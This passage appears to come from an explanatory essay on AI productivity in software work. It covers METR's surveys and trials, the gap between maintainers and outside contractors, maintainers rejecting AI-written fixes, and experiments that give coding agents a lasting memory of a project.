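METR nevertheless surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. METR (2026) reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked. The two can differ because people take on tasks that AI has made faster. A researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in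 March 2025, when the first trial was under way. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

### Stronger evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is a better test of Amodei's claim because it included data on how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the recent doubling in pace to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the doubling. On a simple reading, AI was adding about 80% to the pace of progress, at least four times Amodei's February figure. But METR's estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment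 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The assessment makes Amodei's claim that AI was helping more likely to be true. It doesn't overturn the result of the trial, which timed single tasks done with much older models.

In July, Kwa had cited Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must be making individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. His argument also relies on the amount of code, a measure that Becker and colleagues avoided because AI can inflate it.

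### Better models, but not always more finished work

Giving everyone the same task is one way to stop participants from holding back tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because all participants had AI, the pilot can't show how much faster they were than people working without it.

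A newer model may make much less difference in everyday work. On June 12, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, developers merged work at almost the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise that rate either, but starting to use a coding agent made a much bigger difference.

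Hua's comparison used a later version of Opus than METR's and wasn't randomized, so the two results don't directly conflict. But if developers can lose access to their best model without merging noticeably less, something other than the model's skill at single tasks is probably limiting how much they finish.

### Where the extra software is

Patel had also asked Amodei why there was no "renaissance of software" if the tools were so good. Two later studies suggest that developers are producing more, but that much of the extra output is held up or has few users.

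In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled, but only ten months after the order. Each reviewer then had about twice as many to handle. Automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes later reversed didn't rise, which is some reassurance about quality.

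The gain also grew with practice. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. Better models could account for some of that, but the increase was still 50% after strict controls for the calendar month. The developers, rather than the AI, may have learned on the job what to ask of the AI and how to check its work. METR's first trial, which found no clear improvement over 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, may have been too short to detect such learning.

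Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. That figure excludes unsupervised agents, which can't release software directly, so it is more fairly compared with the 140% increase. More new apps have appeared in the app stores since early 2025, but downloads and reviews haven't risen to match.

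The researchers blame the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes, testing, and adapting a product to what users want. Demirer expects AI to remove such bottlenecks unless they depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of what Patel's video editors learn in their first six months is institutional knowledge.

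## Comparing people who know a project with people who do not

If on-the-job learning matters in software, a maintainer should be much better at working on their project than an equally skilled stranger. METR has measured that difference on a small scale and compared AI agents with both. The maintainer has what Kwa and colleagues call *context*, which is information that experienced employees use for a task but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. In their example of a bug in a software package, the maintainer can guess the cause from similar past bugs and knows the code well enough to find the fault. Knowing the organisation's priorities also helps the maintainer choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix.

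### METR's test on its own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal projects, all of which METR's staff had already fixed in the course of their work, and split one in two to make six tasks. Contractors attempted four of the tasks, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted all six. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's pull request, giving 0.75 or 1 to work they could merge and 0.25 or 0 to work they couldn't.

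The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The largest gap was on Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 93. The models failed all 31 attempts at it.

How surprising that is depends on whose time is used as the task's length. In this analysis, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in METR's formula. Five minutes is 2.96 doublings below o1's horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 2.96), or 86%. Ninety-three minutes is 1.25 doublings above it, so the predicted rate is σ(−0.6 × 1.25), or 32%. The table shows the same calculation for all four tasks that have both times.

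| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 86% | 35% | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 28% | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 86% | 38% | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 86% | 32% | 0 |

The predicted success rates average 80% with the maintainers' times and 33% with the contractors'. o1's average score was 0.43, closer to the contractors' figure, though a score isn't quite a success rate. But o1 did as well on two of the five-minute tasks as the maintainers' times predict, and scored zero on the other two tasks. The test had only four tasks, one contractor time for each, and three models from 2024, so it can't support a stronger conclusion than METR's cautious one, that the results are "not inconsistent" with contractor times.

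Even the contractor's time doesn't fully explain o1's failures on Issue 11. At a 32% success rate, o1 would fail eight times in a row only about 1 time in 22 if the attempts were independent. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail, so the attempts probably weren't independent, and o1 probably couldn't do this task.

The contractors and the models also struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and asked what DVC was (a program for tracking versions of data). The models knew the tools but had trouble navigating the wider codebase. A model can therefore score like a newcomer even if it has the knowledge the newcomer is missing.

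Whether task times come from people who know the project may also affect the benchmark trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real fixes to open-source projects. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Time horizons on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that the estimates are furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which would understate weaker models' time horizons and overstate the growth rate.

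### Familiar tasks and unwritten knowledge in the trial

The developers in METR's randomized trial had made an average of about 1,500 commits (saved changes) to their projects, so they had plenty of context. Before each task in the second half of the trial's tasks, Becker and colleagues asked them to rate their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5 and to say how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated their experience 4 or 5, and on tasks they said they could do from memory. METR calls this moderate evidence.

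A larger slowdown on familiar tasks is what one would expect if AI needs to learn on the job, but the study asked developers about their experience with types of task, not parts of the project. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) for the first time and thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Git hooks work the same way in every project, so this developer lacked general programming knowledge rather than knowledge of the project. AI could even provide information about the project that its developer lacked. Another participant asked Cursor how the project tested a certain feature and learned of a helper function they hadn't known existed. Experts also have less time to save on familiar tasks, so the slowdown could be larger on those tasks even if AI worked equally well on unfamiliar ones.

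Developers' remarks about unwritten knowledge are more directly relevant. One told METR that AI acts like a new contributor and doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Another gave the example of a line of code that has to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developers know this because they know the data the code will handle, and they found such knowledge very hard to give to the model. But METR didn't count how often missing knowledge of this kind caused a failure. It also sometimes asked developers targeted questions, which may have influenced their answers.

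### Written down, unwritten or just unreliable

These findings have three possible explanations. The AI may have lacked, or failed to use, written knowledge about the project. It may have needed unwritten knowledge that people pick up by working on the project. Or it may have made mistakes that more context wouldn't have prevented. Only the second explanation makes a strong case for continual learning, because someone can supply documents at the start of each session, and a more reliable model makes fewer mistakes even when it is new to a project.

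An experiment that METR ran on tasks from the trial helps to separate them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 issues from two of the projects. It passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time that the issues had taken the maintainers.

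METR had read all 18 issues and believed that none required private knowledge. The two projects discuss everything in public and are well documented. So the agent fell short even though the standards it had to meet were there to read, and unwritten knowledge can't be the main reason. (METR picked issues that came with thorough tests, which may be more clearly specified than most.)

The agent's 38% success rate is also higher than a newcomer's handicap would suggest. The issues took maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour. With the same illustrative slope as before, the predicted success rate is 44%. If a newcomer's handicap made the issues count as 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's own project, the predicted rate would be 6% to 17%, below the lower end of METR's margin of error for the measured rate. In this sample, not knowing the project seems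 to have done little to stop the agent from writing code that worked, but the agent had trouble meeting the standard that maintainers accept.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR adjusted for this strictness when it estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

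METR doesn't regard this as a basic limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Newer models also did better. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures changed from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed but was poorly written, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Those gains came from better models that started afresh on every task. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so today's rejection rate may be quite different.

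The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted. Whether a change is acceptable evidently depends partly on the reviewer's judgment, which is hard to learn from a style guide. A regular contributor learns what a particular reviewer will object to, much as Patel's video editors learn his tastes.

### Whether reading the code is enough

When Amodei offered coding as a case where AI doesn't need to learn on the job, Patel first answered that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. He suspected this was why AI had advanced so quickly in programming, and didn't know how many other jobs had anything like it. Amodei replied that, if so, reading the codebase had given the model everything a person would have had to learn. He said an employee might need six months to understand the code, but "the model just did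 it in the context".

The two positions are close on programming, since under both an agent can get much of what it needs from the code. They differ on how much other work is like that. METR's comparisons can't settle this difference because they all concern software.

They do show a weakness in Amodei's reply, which assumes that the code contains what the person knows. The code includes the line that has to stay for backwards compatibility, but it may not include the reason for keeping it. Patel's argument also has a weakness. The projects in METR's 18-issue test had an excellent external memory, and the agent still produced nothing ready to merge. A better memory of its own might not have helped the agent, because it didn't follow the instructions already available to it.

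Large projects also contain more than a model can read at once. At ten tokens a line, the average project in the trial is about 11 million tokens, while Amodei was talking about contexts of one million. An agent therefore has to choose what to read. *Stratum* (2026), which proposes a memory for coding agents, includes a study of 752 real bug fixes. The median fix changed two files, and those files plus the ones they directly import made up less than 10% of the project. The relevant code may well fit into the context if the agent can find it.

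Finding the other files that a change requires is harder because 47% of the pairs of files that developers changed together had no traceable connection through imports or tests. A maintainer may remember that changing one file means changing the other. The project's history shows this link but the code doesn't, so an agent could in principle learn it by studying the history, without months on the job.

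### Giving coding agents a lasting memory

Several recent experiments gave coding agents a memory of a project by storing notes or records outside the model, without changing its weights. This counts as continual learning in the broad sense if the agent gets better and stays better.

*Stratum* reports the most impressive result. In 21 of 24 trials, a fresh agent given notes that a different model had written in an earlier session identified the file that caused a bug. An agent that could only search the project did so in 6 of 24. But the trials covered only eight bugs, and the notes seem to come from earlier investigations of the same bugs, which would make the experiment more like taking over a colleague's half-finished work than getting better at a job.

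Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, came closer to testing the latter. They had an agent work through up to 35 earlier tasks from a project in chronological order while a memory system took notes. The agent then attempted a new task from the same project. It ran in Claude Code with the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers blocked the websites where it could have looked up the real fix. (With open web access it had solved 93% of the tasks, compared with 73% without.)

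On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, memory raised its success rate from 35.3% to 42.6% at best, and one of the five memory systems produced no gain when the history was longest. Memory mostly helped the agent change the right lines within a file, since agents without memory already found the right files about as often. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, the average success rate with the longest histories was 93.3%, slightly below the 94% without memory. Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to memory. Typically, the agent followed an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

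When the researchers gave the agent the complete records of its earlier work instead of notes, it took 34% fewer steps than an agent with no memory. It searched and read less, though it had to process several times as much text. This is a small part of the advantage a maintainer has over a stranger. If steps take equally long, cutting a third of them makes an agent about one and a half times as quick, while METR's maintainers were at least five times as quick as its contractors. The maintainers had presumably also done far more than 35 earlier tasks.

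Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured learning separately from skill. They ran each system twice on a sequence of related problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. Their normalized gain is

(*r*ₑ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘ − *r*₀)

where *r*ₑ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ the score without it and *r*ₘ the highest possible score. A system that learned nothing would get zero. The best result across six kinds of work was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context. It beat systems built specially to manage memory.

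That system gained clearly on sales forecasting but hardly at all on a sequence of 19 software issues from two projects. The code may act as the external memory Patel describes, recording most of what an agent needs, so that the agent loses little by starting afresh. The agent may equally have failed to learn something useful. Asawa and colleagues had experts confirm that experience ought to help on each kind of work, which favours the second explanation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

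Other researchers try to recover unwritten conventions from records of past work, such as code changes and review comments. In *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent attempts changes that developers have already made, compares its versions with theirs, and distils the differences into a document of the project's conventions. The method targets the kind of failure that METR's reviewers saw, and it doesn't rely on the agent to judge its own work. However, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the study centres on a single project. The survey also describes a method that turns review comments into standing instructions, which might capture some of a reviewer's preferences.

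*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) found that memory built from a project's history also helped agents find the code to change, but mainly when the history held something similar to the new problem. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports gains in fixing issues and adding features, again without retraining the model. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers tried a smaller intervention, reminding a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding, and saw no measurable improvement.

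The memories in these studies all draw on code, past changes, written comments or an agent's own earlier sessions. The studies show that notes can supply some of a maintainer's context, and that agents often use them badly. They don't test the knowledge that METR's developers found hardest to pass on, such as what the data will look like or why an odd line of code has to stay. Testing that would mean putting an agent on a team for months, letting colleagues correct it as they would a new hire, and comparing it with an identical agent that started afresh each day.
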